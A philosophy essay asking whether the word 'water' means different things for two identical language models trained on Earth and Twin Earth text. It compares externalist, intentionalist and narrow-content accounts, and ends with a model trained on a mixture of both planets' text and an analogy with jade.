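Ostertag considers several repairs. One is to say that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply the word to pure H2O and not to pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which isn't pure. Looking only at their scientific conversations doesn't help, because a chemist who needs a warm water bath and one studying the effects of isotopes will count different samples as water. Even if there were a correct set of expert uses, something would have to make ordinary speakers defer to it, and a naive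 externalist can't appeal to the speakers' beliefs or abilities. Another repair is to reject the theory of explanation and say that the externalist need only identify H2O's place in the word's history. Ostertag answers that this explains nothing once everyone knows that oxygen has a place in that history too.

This is a serious problem for naive externalism, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the twins. The externalist explains the difference between the two models by the contrast between H2O and XYZ, and Ostertag grants that word history can explain that contrast. If his objection succeeds, word history alone doesn't make either model's word refer, but that gives no reason to think the two words refer to the same thing.

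People face the oxygen problem too, since oxygen was part of the history of Oscar1's word. Whatever solves it for him might also solve it for a model. An obvious candidate is his understanding that water is a liquid, which Putnam's and Nimtz's accounts both include with the words "same liquid". A model on either planet can learn from its training text that water is something people pour and drink. What the twins have in common would then restrict the word to a liquid, and the word's history would determine which liquid. Ostertag could fairly say that this is no longer naive externalism. He accepts that models' words could refer if models can intend to refer, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

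### Words without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) conclude that neither model's word refers to anything. They argue that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases like this one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat her word referred to, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. They also argue more generally that any string of marks could belong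 to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the person who produces it has to determine which one it belongs to. The intentions don't have to be conscious, and a child can have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing to training, which teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which. Engineers use the same kind of network on proteins and brain scans, and according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in the numbers a network processes marks them as language. They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the writer meant the animal or the equipment.

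This last point holds only for the embedding table. In later layers, a word's vector (its list of numbers) also reflects the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for different senses. So a model can distinguish the two kinds of bat internally. It can't distinguish H2O from XYZ in this way, though Oscar1 couldn't distinguish them either.

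Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the outputs seem meaningful because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. They call the result ersatz meaning. Applied to the twins, this view would make the truth values in the table depend on the readers. If someone sent the Earth model's sentence "Water is XYZ" to Twin Earth, an externalist would say that it was still false. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a reader there could take it as a truth about the local liquid without misreading it, because the sentence would have no meaning of its own.

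Hattiangadi and Schoubye end with a case that closely resembles the twin models. Suppose that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on their text would plausibly end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. The case is a reply to Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who think that a model's output can take its meaning from the training text, somewhat as a photocopy takes its meaning from the original. On their account, this is possible because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the English* case to argue that the model is sensitive only to statistics.

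Externalists can accept that the weights would be the same and still reject the conclusion that the models' word "water" refers to nothing. If XYZ had replaced H2O throughout Oscar1's life, he would have said the same things. Putnam concluded that his word would then have referred to XYZ, and nobody takes this to show that his actual word refers to nothing. The example also doesn't seem to support the conclusion, because English* speakers understand English* text as well as English speakers understand English text.

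The remaining disagreement is about why Kripke's account includes an intention. Koch thinks the intention is there to keep later use in line with earlier use, so anything else that does this is enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no deference without an intention. In Kripke's aardvark example, the owner has a new intention and also uses the name in a new way, so the example fits both readings. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that reference may require only an implicit intention to use words as one's community does, and they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children. Whether a model can have even this implicit intention is an open question.

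### Text that a model does not treat as coming from a world

Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) propose another condition for meaning in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*. A thinker must treat its sensory representations as having an outside cause and try to explain them with a model of an external world. On their view, an actual connection to the world is neither necessary nor sufficient. A brain in a vat, which receives artificial signals in place of sensory ones, can have meaningful thoughts because it takes the signals to come from a world. They argue that language models' processing isn't about anything, even if people wrote their text and cameras took their pictures, because the models don't treat the text as something that anyone meant to communicate.

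Oved and colleagues give the example of Carol, who is in Paris and hears from a stranger who saw a coyote at a desert zoo. She had never heard of coyotes, and now knows only that "coyote" is the name of something found in the desert. They say that she can already think about what are in fact coyotes, and can ask whether they are animals. Carol knows as little about coyotes as Luke knows about Peano, and a language model can have far more information about either. What matters to Oved and colleagues is that she takes the stranger's remark to be about something in the world.

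Whether language models do anything similar is partly an empirical question. Oved and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment as evidence that models have no coherent picture of the world. The models tested could describe a ball correctly but couldn't work out how a round object affects the stability of a structure. Results like this go out of date as models improve. Mandelkern and Linzen cite an opposing argument, that a model may learn to represent what a writer is trying to communicate because this helps it predict the next word. A model that did this would treat text as coming from a writer, though not necessarily as evidence about rivers and rain. In any case, the twins process their text identically, so either both meet the condition or neither does. The condition could determine whether their words refer, but not which liquid they refer to.

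Oved and colleagues don't take sides on the original Twin Earth case. They think it is better to describe each person's mental states and how these relate to things in the world than to ask whether two people share a concept, which they consider unhelpful. For the twin models, this description would list the identical weights, the two corpora and the two liquids. But a user who reads "There is no water on Twin Earth" will still want to know whether it's true, and the description doesn't settle that without a view of what "water" refers to.

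### Identical files that differ in meaning

Some people will find it absurd that two identical files could differ in meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises this objection against philosophers who think that only chatbots can refer, because people have trained them through conversation. Suppose that a model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. The original model and the chatbot are then identical, but on this view only the chatbot understands language. If people upload and copy both files, there will soon be many identical files, only some of which understand language. Søgaard also imagines that two companies fine-tune copies of a model, one to be non-sexist and the other to be socialist, and that the two copies turn out identical, which raises the question of whether their identical outputs would mean different things.

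An externalist can say that "water" refers to the same liquid for two copies of one model, because both copies learned the word from the same pretraining text. The twin models learned it from different writers, so on the externalist view their words refer to different liquids. That difference doesn't imply that one twin understands more than the other, since they could understand language equally well or equally badly.

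Suppose someone stores both twins' files on one server and mixes up the labels. No test of the files could show which model was trained on which world's text, but externalists hold that there is still a fact about this, and that what "water" refers to in a model's output depends on it. Davidson's example of sunburn is similar, because a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if another burn is identical.

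Computers also allow a case that has no obvious human equivalent. Some storage systems save space by keeping only one copy of identical files, so a user who asks for the Twin Earth model might receive the copy that came from Earth, labeled as the Twin Earth model. An externalist could say that the model's word "water" refers to H2O, because the weights came from training on Earth, or to XYZ, because the user chose the Twin Earth model. Theories designed for people give little guidance on which answer is right.

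Søgaard also thinks word history is too permissive a test. If contact with text were enough, a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a period would count as understanding language. Mandelkern and Linzen can avoid this result, since they allow that using a word to refer may require drawing some of the usual inferences from it. Søgaard thinks internal structure and outside causes both contribute, with color words depending more on internal structure and proper names more on outside causes. If Koch is right about kind words, "water" depends more on outside causes, as proper names do.

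### The same vector with different contents

These arguments are mainly about words, but externalism also covers thoughts. The closest thing to a thought in a language model is a vector of activations. Suppose both models process "water is wet" and compute the same vector, v, for "water" in some layer. If v represents the liquid that the model's word "water" refers to, it represents H2O in the Earth model and XYZ in the Twin Earth model.

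Content therefore can't be a property of the vector alone. If it were, there would be a function C that gave the content of any vector, and C(v) would be the same for both models. The function needs at least one more input, such as the history h of the word in the model's training text:

C(v, h on Earth) = H2O, and C(v, h on Twin Earth) = XYZ.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that reference does not depend on how a symbol enters into a network's calculations. The twin models support only a weaker claim, that the calculations are not enough to determine reference. The calculations could still be necessary. For example, a model's word "water" might refer to water rather than oxygen only because the model represents water as a liquid.

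Even if the word "water" refers to a liquid, it doesn't follow that the vector v represents that liquid. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that most effects do not represent their causes, so it isn't enough that H2O figures somewhere in the history of v. Something has to make v a representation, perhaps its part in producing the word "water" or, on theories based on selection history, whatever led training to keep it. Otherwise, v has no content in either model. Even if v does represent one of the two liquids, its numbers cannot be used to tell which.

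## What the twin models' words have in common

If externalists are right, the twin models' word "water" refers to two different liquids. The word still has the same role inside each model, so a defender of narrow content can say that it also has a content common to both models. This content might be the word's connections to other words, a rule that assigns it a reference in each environment, or a division of the ways the world could turn out.

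### Conceptual role

In 1986 the philosopher Ned Block proposed that narrow content is conceptual role, the part that a word or mental symbol plays in reasoning and decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thinker uses a symbol, \*, whose meaning we don't know. The thinker tends to believe P\*Q when they believe both P and Q, and tends to believe both P and Q when they believe P\*Q. It seems reasonable to conclude that \* means "and". A defender of conceptual role can add that this pattern is all there is to meaning "and".

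Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the idea to text-trained models. They use the example of a postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, for intelligent ants, be a pheromone. The concept's role, meaning how it connects with payment, letters and delivery, determines what the concept is. The stamps themselves can't, because nobody has considered all the possible ones. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. A model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters to have them delivered has already learned part of the concept's role.

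According to Piantadosi and Hill, what a model means depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and nobody can determine this from its training data or architecture. The twins' internal states are related in the same way, so "water" has the same role in both. If the only difference between the two corpora is that "H2O" and "XYZ" are swapped, the two formulas also have the same role.

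Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's full role, which matters for some concepts and not others, so they don't claim that all meaning is narrow. If the full role of "water" includes the liquid, the twins share only the part of the role that is inside them. They also say that "water" was meaningful before anyone knew what water is made of, and that the discovery linked the word to "hydrogen" and "oxygen" and led people to revise what it referred to. Putnam would accept that the discovery added these links but deny that it changed what the word referred to.

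Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of this kind isn't enough for meaning. An electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on follows the same pattern as "and", but it may be just part of an electrical panel. They think the pattern amounts to "and" only if P and Q already express something true or false, which they deny for language models. A defender can reply that "water" has a far richer role than two rules could capture, with links to rain, thirst, boats and much else. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\* case, in which people with a different language write text that produces the same weights, challenges the whole network of links at once. If the objection is right, the twins' shared structure doesn't give their words a shared meaning.

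### A function from contexts to contents

The philosophers Stephen White and Jerry Fodor defined narrow content by what it is supposed to do. It is whatever the two Oscars share that gives one of them thoughts about H2O and the other thoughts about XYZ, given their different environments. In mathematical terms, it is a function that takes a context and returns a wide content. For the twins' word "water",

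N(Earth) = H2O, and N(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

The function C gives the content of a vector v together with a word history h. If we hold v fixed and let h vary, we get N, where N(h) = C(v, h). The twins have the same v, so they have the same N.

The context has to include where the thinker acquired the concept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Oscar1 would not start thinking about XYZ the moment someone transported him to Twin Earth. Likewise, copying the Earth model onto a computer on Twin Earth would not change the context that matters for "water". White's version has separate inputs for the context in which someone acquires a concept and the context in which they use it. This suits language models well because pretraining and later conversations are separate events. What "water" refers to depends mainly on pretraining, and what "you" refers to depends on the conversation.

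One drawback, which Fodor acknowledged, is that nobody can say in ordinary English what the narrow content is, because the English words would have wide contents of their own. It also isn't clear which contexts the function should cover, a problem Block and Robert Stalnaker raised for a close relative of Fodor's account. The mental sentence that Oscar1 expresses as "water is wet" could, in some possible mental language, mean that dogs have fur. If every context containing that mental sentence counts, the function covers cases that have nothing to do with water. If only contexts where it means that water is wet count, the function leaves out Twin Earth. Counting only contexts where it has the same narrow content would be circular, because the function is supposed to define narrow content.

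The English\* case creates the same difficulty for models, because identical weights could come from writers who used "water" for something quite different. A defender could limit the function to planets where people use "water" for a drinkable liquid in their lakes. But then the description would explain much of what narrow content was supposed to explain.

### Each planet as the actual world

Critics also object that N is not a content, because it doesn't determine when a sentence is true. If Lake Superior is full of XYZ, "Lake Superior is full of water" is false when Oscar1 says it and true when Oscar2 does, although N is the same for both. Block's conceptual roles face the same objection, and he left open whether a role is a kind of content or only helps to determine one.

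Chalmers's account of narrow content does give truth conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the narrow content of a thought divides the ways the world could be, as far as anyone can tell without evidence, into those that fit the thought and those that don't. If chemists on Earth had discovered that the liquid in the lakes was XYZ, people would have concluded that water was XYZ, not that the lakes contained no water.

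Chalmers finds narrow content by asking questions in which we treat a world as actual, such as "If the liquid in the lakes is XYZ, is it water?" The answer to that question is yes. If we instead ask "If the lakes had contained XYZ, would they have contained water?", we treat the XYZ world as an alternative to the actual one, and the answer is no, because water is actually H2O.

The table applies both ways of considering a world to two sentences. In it, Earth and Twin Earth are two possible versions of a single planet. The world taken as actual determines what "water" refers to. The last two columns show whether each sentence, with that reference, is true of each world.

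| Sentence | Taken as actual | True of Earth? | True of Twin Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water is H2O. | Earth | **Yes** | Yes |
| Water is H2O. | Twin Earth | No | **No** |
| The lakes contain water. | Earth | **Yes** | No |
| The lakes contain water. | Twin Earth | No | **Yes** |

Each row gives a wide content. In the first row, "water" refers to H2O, so "Water is H2O" amounts to "H2O is H2O", which is true of any world. In the second row, the sentence amounts to "XYZ is H2O", which is true of none. The bold cells, where the sentence describes the world taken as actual, give the narrow content. "The lakes contain water" is true whichever world is actual, but "Water is H2O" is true only if the actual world is like Earth. This explains how "Water is H2O" could be a discovery even though, with Earth as the actual world, it could not have been false.

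The twins share what is in the bold cells. The wide contents of the Earth model's sentences are in the Earth rows, and those of its twin's sentences are in the Twin Earth rows.

One can also get the bold cells from Fodor's function by finding the wide content in each context and checking whether it is true there. But this method covers only contexts that contain the thought itself. If a model writes "There are no language models," the sentence is false in every context the method covers, since each one includes the model that writes it. Chalmers's account also covers worlds without language models, where the sentence is true.

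Chalmers developed the account for human thoughts, but users could try something similar with the twins. They could describe a world whose lakes and rivers contain XYZ, ask each model to suppose that this is the actual world, and then ask whether water is H2O. Both models would give the same answer. The description would have to avoid "water" and any other word open to a Twin Earth case, and critics doubt that enough words would be left to write it. It would also have to indicate where in the world the model is.

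### Does a language model have a "here"?

People associate "water" with a description something like "the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes around here". Putnam's twins need the words "around here" because both planets exist in the same universe, so the rest of the description fits both liquids. "Here" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and in what circumstances. For Oscar1, it refers to somewhere on Earth.

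In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy ask where a language model is, if its word "here" is supposed to pick out its location. If it is where the computer is, an Earth model running on a Twin Earth server would use "water" for XYZ, and a model running on both planets would have two locations. If it is where the user is, the reference of "water" would change from one user to the next. Choosing the planet where the writers lived gives the answer externalists want, but it is unclear why the writers' "here" should also be the model's.

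Chalmers's language-only thinker can't point to things it perceives, but it can use words like "this" for the text it receives. So perhaps the description could refer to text instead of a place, as in "whatever the uses of 'water' in my training text come from". This picks out H2O for the Earth model and XYZ for its twin, without requiring either model to have a location.

The substitute has several problems. It still contains an indexical, "my", so the model has to represent itself in some way. The model also needs the idea of training text, which twins trained only on writing from before the 1780s could hardly have learned. A user could explain machine learning in the prompt, but it would be strange if "water" lacked its narrow content until someone did so. The description "what people call 'water'" needs only ideas that eighteenth-century writers had, but people on the two planets call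 different liquids "water", so the description would have to specify the people around here.

The substitute also makes "water is wet" partly a claim about a word. A model that had learned both English and French would then associate different narrow contents with "water" and "eau", even if it used the two words in the same way. The phrase "come from" also brings in the history of the word "water" and raises Ostertag's question of why "water" refers to H2O and not to the oxygen in H2O. Adding "the liquid that" would help exclude oxygen, but the description would still just restate the externalist's theory of reference and add that the model represents it.

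The substitute is more plausible as a philosopher's description of what determines reference than as something inside the model. Fodor's function can use the substitute this way because it takes the context as an input and doesn't require the thinker to describe that context. Chalmers's account requires more of the thinker, who has to consider a world from a particular position in it.

### When the corpus changes

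Block recognized a problem with conceptual role. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the other words, a view philosophers call holism, then any change in one word's use could change the meaning of every other word. This isn't a problem for exact twins, whose corpora and weights are the same. But real models would at best be near twins, and conceptual role would be of little use if one extra chemistry text in the Earth model's training data changed the meaning of all its words.

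In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) test how much meanings change when a corpus grows. They represent each word as a vector and distinguish its position from its distances to other words. Rotating all the vectors together can change every position without changing the distances. They argue that only the distances matter for meaning, and they look mainly at each word's nearest neighbors.

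The first test counted which words occurred within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, then repeated the count after adding a Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words. Stein uses "glass" twice and Hemingway uses it five times, and all nine of the nearest neighbors listed for it changed. Words like "saucer" and "waiter" replaced "chandeliers" and "prisms". Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway uses it only three times. The similarity scores for "know" all changed slightly, but it kept the same nine neighbors in the same order.

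They then trained a small neural network on 143 million words of Wikipedia, and another on the same text plus 21 million words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Can" had the same ten nearest neighbors in both networks, with the last two in reverse order. "Atomism", which appears nine times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the encyclopedia, had seven of its ten nearest neighbors in common.

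Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They reply to critics that communication requires similar meanings, not identical ones. Asked how similar is enough, they answer that success in communication may be a matter of degree, or that researchers could find the threshold by seeing when people complain of misunderstandings.

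The tables cover only four words, and neural network training is partly random, so some of the differences in the second test may not come from the added text. Still, the results suggest that a stray chemistry lesson in an old corpus would greatly change a rare word like "hydrogen" and barely affect "rain". For near twins, a defender of conceptual role can say that most words have very similar narrow contents in the two models, but not that those contents are identical.

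### Mirror Man and two identical chats

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made a more general case against narrow content in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). In *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (2021), Bourget and Mendelovici summarize the book's thesis as the claim that every version of internalism about mental content is either false or "pointless".

In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) say that a content is, or at least determines, a function from indices to truth values. An index lists whatever the truth of a thought is relative to, such as a possible world. They hold that narrow content is useful only if, together with the right index, it gives each thought its actual truth value. A world alone isn't enough, because two duplicates in identical offices in the same world can both think "I am in room 250" when only one of them is.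 Their thoughts then have the same narrow content but different truth values. Adding the thinker to the index solves this, and it also works for the twin models, since "Water is H2O" can be true relative to the Earth model and false relative to its twin.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's main counterexample is Mirror Man, whose brain has two halves that are mirror images. Each half thinks "Kit is human" at the same moment. In one half, "Kit" refers to a person on his left, and in the other to a wax replica on his right. The two thoughts have the same world, thinker, time and narrow content, but only one is true. The index could include further items, such as a location, but they have further counterexamples. They think that expanding the index enough to deal with all of them, such as by adding the individual thought itself, leads to an extreme form of relativism about truth. Jerzak (2020), in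 *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists.

A language model in ordinary use could be in much the same position as Mirror Man, though no human being is. A server can run one model on two chats at once. Suppose two users send the same message about "Kit", who is a person in one case and a wax figure in the other. The model computes the same activations for both and writes "Kit is human" in each chat. If a chat can determine what a name refers to, as Koch allows, one of these sentences is true and the other is false.

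Chalmers has replied that mirror images are not exactly alike, but this doesn't help with the chats, which are exact copies. Hattiangadi's reply that Mirror Man's two halves are in effect two thinkers works better here, since it is natural to treat each chat as a separate thinker. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that these replies don't cover. Chalmers has also suggested that a thought's content could depend on which particular thought it is, as long as everything the content depends on is internal. Exact duplicates might then have different contents, so the twins would not be guaranteed to share any content.

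*Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* (2022) argues that internalists can deny that duplicates' thoughts differ in truth value. Anyone who accepts that only the Earth model's sentence "Water is H2O" is true can't give this reply. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to distinguish thoughts with indexicals from thoughts without them, which she thinks makes many of their examples irrelevant. The room-number case depends on "I", but "Kit is human" contains no obvious indexical.

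### An internalist who gives models no meaning

Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. They first say that word history is a suitable explanation only for a narrow class of words, such as names and words for natural kinds. "Democracy" and "love" also have histories, but these lead back to concepts, not objects. Words like "here" and "us" require a speaker with a location and intentions.

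They then argue that even if things outside a speaker help determine what a word refers to, the speaker's mind determines how it refers and which theory of reference is true of it. They call this meta-internalism, a term from Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja. This view is compatible with Putnam's verdict, because the liquid on Earth could determine that Oscar1 refers to H2O while something in his mind makes the reference of "water" depend on the nature of the liquid. In Fodor's terms, the mind would supply the function N and the environment its input.

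Baggio and Murphy go further and favor a theory on which words are instructions to the brain's systems for thinking, planning and reasoning. They describe two men hunting each other. We can say that John chased James athletically but not skillfully, and that James chased John skillfully but not athletically. Both sentences seem to describe the same event, but no event could be both skillful and unskillful. Baggio and Murphy conclude that this puzzle has more to do with human cognition than with the external world.

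Baggio and Murphy say that language models lack the cognitive systems that give words meaning, so internalism doesn't apply to the models either. They therefore don't give the answer one might expect from an internalist, that the twins' words have the same meaning. They support their view mainly by citing other work. They first call the claim about reference valid for a narrow class of words, but end by denying that any of a model's words refer.

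They also want people to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano contains errors. They suggest that a model's text can be about something without referring to it. A summary about electrons has the same subject matter it would have if a person had written it. But this leaves the twins' case open. "Water is wet" would have been about H2O if a person on Earth had written it, and about XYZ if a person on Twin Earth had. Aboutness would then be wide. It would be narrow only if the subject were something more general, such as the liquid that people drink.

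### Identical behavior and different truth values

Fodor's main argument for narrow content was about behavior. People act as they do because of what they believe and want, so the contents of these states must help cause their actions. A thing's causal powers depend on what it is like inside, and duplicates are alike inside, so there must be a kind of content they share. Causal powers have to be compared in the same environment, because an astronaut who lifts 100 kilograms on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who can't do it on Earth.

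The twin models meet this test exactly. Replacing one with the other in the middle of a chat would not change the next word. The weights and the prompt already explain that word, but only as the result of billions of calculations. Narrow content would give a shorter explanation that also covers other models. If asked what to give a thirsty guest, both twins may answer "water" because of the word's connections with thirst and drinking, and a third model with different weights may give the same answer for the same reason.

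Tyler Burge replied to Fodor that scientists often classify things by their normal environment. A heart is a different kind of organ from one that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. By 1995, Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. But even if Burge is right that wide content can explain behavior, it can't explain why the twins behave identically, because they differ in wide content.

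Narrow content doesn't determine which of the twin models' sentences are true. Both models may write "There is no water on Twin Earth", and for the same reasons, but only the Earth model is right. From the shared content, a user could work out that the sentence is true if the model's word "water" comes from people who drank H2O, and false if they drank XYZ. To know which, the user would still have to find out where the training text came from.

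## A model trained on a mixture of both planets' text

Suppose developers collect modern text from both planets, shuffle it and train a single model on it. Nine tenths of the uses of "water" come from Earth and one tenth from Twin Earth, and nothing in the corpus indicates which planet a passage comes from. The vocabulary has one token for "water", so text from both planets shapes the same row of the embedding table. An externalist who knew where each twin model's text came from could say what "water" referred to for that model, but could still be unsure about the mixed model even after learning the origin of every passage.

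The word "water" might refer to H2O, because most of the text is about H2O. It might refer to both liquids, as "jade" refers to two minerals, or it might not refer determinately to either. The model might also have learned two words with the same spelling, or what "water" refers to might depend on the prompt. Knowing what a model would learn from such a corpus makes these answers easier to judge.

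### Predicting text of unknown origin

Let p(t | c) be the proportion of cases in which the token t comes next after the context c, and let q(t | c) be the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss after that context is

−Σ p(t | c) log q(t | c),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when q equals p. Any other q adds Σ p(t | c) log [p(t | c) / q(t | c)], which is always positive. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities toward the true proportions.

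Every passage comes from one planet or the other, so

p(t | c) = P(Earth | c) × p(t | c, Earth) + P(Twin Earth | c) × p(t | c, Twin Earth).

The best prediction is thus a weighted average of what writers on the two planets would write next. Each planet's weight is the probability that a passage with this context comes from that planet. If the context includes "water" but gives no clue about the planet, the weights are 0.9 for Earth and 0.1 for Twin Earth. Suppose writers on Earth always follow "the chemical formula of water is" with "H2O", and writers on Twin Earth always follow it with "XYZ". The ideal model then gives "H2O" a probability of 0.9 and "XYZ" a probability of 0.1.

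Now suppose that the passage has already mentioned a compound that comes up 20 times as often in Twin Earth text. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Twin Earth | cue) = (0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 2 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69.

Earth's weight falls to about 0.31, and "XYZ" becomes the more likely formula. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise Twin Earth's weight to about 0.98, so a page of chemistry would usually leave little doubt about which planet it came from.

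Training strongly favors a model that uses such cues. In passages with one cue, a model that ignored it and kept its probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 would have an average loss of 1.62 nats on the formula, compared with 0.62 nats for a model that used the cue.

Training encourages the model to distinguish the two liquids only where writers on the two planets would continue a text differently. After "she was thirsty, so she poured a glass of", writers on both planets might write "water" next with probability 0.6. The weighted average is then 0.6 whatever the weights are, so knowing the planet would not improve the prediction.

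The model might still represent which planet a text is from in passages about thirst or rain, where the planet makes no immediate difference. A story about a thirsty guest might turn to chemistry a page later, and the network can use activations from earlier tokens to predict later ones, so carrying this information forward may help. The model could do this by computing two different vectors for "water", or by computing one vector for "water" and representing the planet separately. If the predictions are equally good, the loss doesn't favor either arrangement.

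Work on ordinary language is consistent with this, although none of it used two words as similar as these. The BERT study that Mandelkern and Linzen cite examined ambiguous words whose senses occur in very different contexts. In the test that Grindrod and colleagues ran on Stein and Hemingway, each word had only one vector, which necessarily blended the two authors' uses. A closer test would replace the chemistry of water in a tenth of an ordinary English corpus, train a small model on the result and compare its vectors for "water" with and without cues.

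In the limiting case, the mixture contains only text from before the 1780s, and the two planets' writers produced exactly the same words. Each Twin Earth passage then has an identical counterpart from Earth, and swapping one for the other would change nothing in the training run. The mixed model would therefore have the same weights as the two models trained on only one planet's text. Only the history of its training text could give its word "water" a different reference from theirs.

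### H2O, because it dominates

On Evans's theory, a word refers to the main source of the information associated with it, so the mixed model's "water" would refer to H2O. People's words also keep their reference despite occasional misuse. A child who once heard an adult call a glass of gin "water" still uses the word to refer to water. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such confusions and mistakes are a problem for theories that rely on word history, and that Michael Devitt developed a theory of this type to deal with them. On Devitt's account, people connect a name to its bearer repeatedly, not only when they first give the name, so a few stray connections need not matter.

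The Twin Earth writers, however, used their word correctly for the liquid in their own rivers. If the model learns "water is XYZ" from one of their textbooks and repeats it, the dominance view implies that the model's sentence is false, even though the textbook's was true.

It is also unclear what to count. Developers often show a model some sources more than once. If they repeated each Twin Earth passage ten times and showed each Earth passage once, about 53% of the uses of "water" in training would come from Twin Earth. The word would then refer to XYZ, although no writer on either planet had written anything different. Evans was concerned with information rather than the number of uses, but this makes the answer harder to predict, because most of the Earth passages could be weather reports while the Twin Earth passages came from chemistry journals. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of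 Proper Names*, argues that Evans's appeal to the dominant source gives counterintuitive results in two kinds of case. The first is when the information comes from the wrong source, and the second is the "qua problem", which resembles Ostertag's question about why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen.

Dominance is still the natural answer for very unequal mixtures. If a corpus of trillions of tokens contained one Twin Earth sentence, almost everyone would agree that the model's word "water" referred to H2O, if it referred to anything. One tenth is a much larger share, and the theory gives no clear point at which the minority begins to affect what the word refers to.

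### Jade

One term can cover two substances. "Jade," for example, refers to both nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron, and jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminum. Putnam compared this to an Earth with plenty of both H2O and XYZ, where people would have called the liquid on Twin Earth "the XYZ kind" of water.

According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, the word "jade" comes from *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", the name sixteenth-century Spanish conquistadors gave to a stone that Mesoamericans wore to cure colic. A misprint in a French translation turned this into "le jade". By the middle of the next century the American sources had disappeared, and Europeans, who had forgotten the stone, used its name for the material of carvings arriving from China. The American stone was jadeite, as Ian Hacking notes in a passage that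 the gemologist Richard Hughes quotes. The traditional Chinese material was nephrite. In 1863 the French chemist Augustin Damour analyzed a piece of jade from China, found that it was a different mineral from nephrite, and named it jadeite.

People use "jade" for old Chinese carvings, most of which are not jadeite, the mineral the word first referred to. Later use evidently broadened the word, so its first use did not fix its reference permanently. An advocate of the broad answer can say that training on a mixture broadens "water" in the same way.

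China had a similar mixture. Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, reports that people there were making nephrite earrings by about 6000 BC, while traders imported jadeite commercially from Burma only after 1784. The Chinese word *yu*, usually translated as "jade", came to cover both. Liu's model trained on Chinese books from before 1840 may be a real example of a mixed model. If its corpus has any text about the Burmese stone, most of the model's uses of *yu* trace back to nephrite and a few to jadeite. The smaller model, trained without books labeled as Qing, should have little or no jadeite in its history, although some of the stone had trickled into China since the thirteenth century.

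But the two minerals became jade because people who had handled both went on using one word for them. Putnam thought that the Chinese did not recognize a difference. Others say that buyers could tell the stones apart by feel and at first called jadeite "new jade". This is plausible, since Barnes describes nephrite as silky and tough, and jadeite rock as harder, denser and blockier in texture. Either way, a community applied the word to both stones. No writer in the mixed corpus has done this with the two liquids. Writers on each planet meant their own planet's liquid, and the developers merely put their sentences in one file. If the planets began to trade, and people on both kept calling the imported liquid "water" after chemists had analyzed it, the comparison with jade would be much better.

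The broad answer also needs a limit. Barnes describes a study by Wen Guang and Jing Zhichun of 268 Neolithic objects that archaeologists had reported as jade. Only 204 were nephrite, and the rest were various other stones. Wen complained that people had applied *yu* so broadly that it had become meaningless. Barnes uses "jade" for the whole group and reserves "true jade" for nephrite and jadeite. If mixing sources is enough to broaden what a model's word refers to, the adult who called gin "water" also broadened it, as long as the remark is in the training text. An advocate of the broad answer could exclude gin because that speaker was mistaken, but this requires a standard for correct use. The only standards available are the two planets' own, and each excludes the other planet's liquid.

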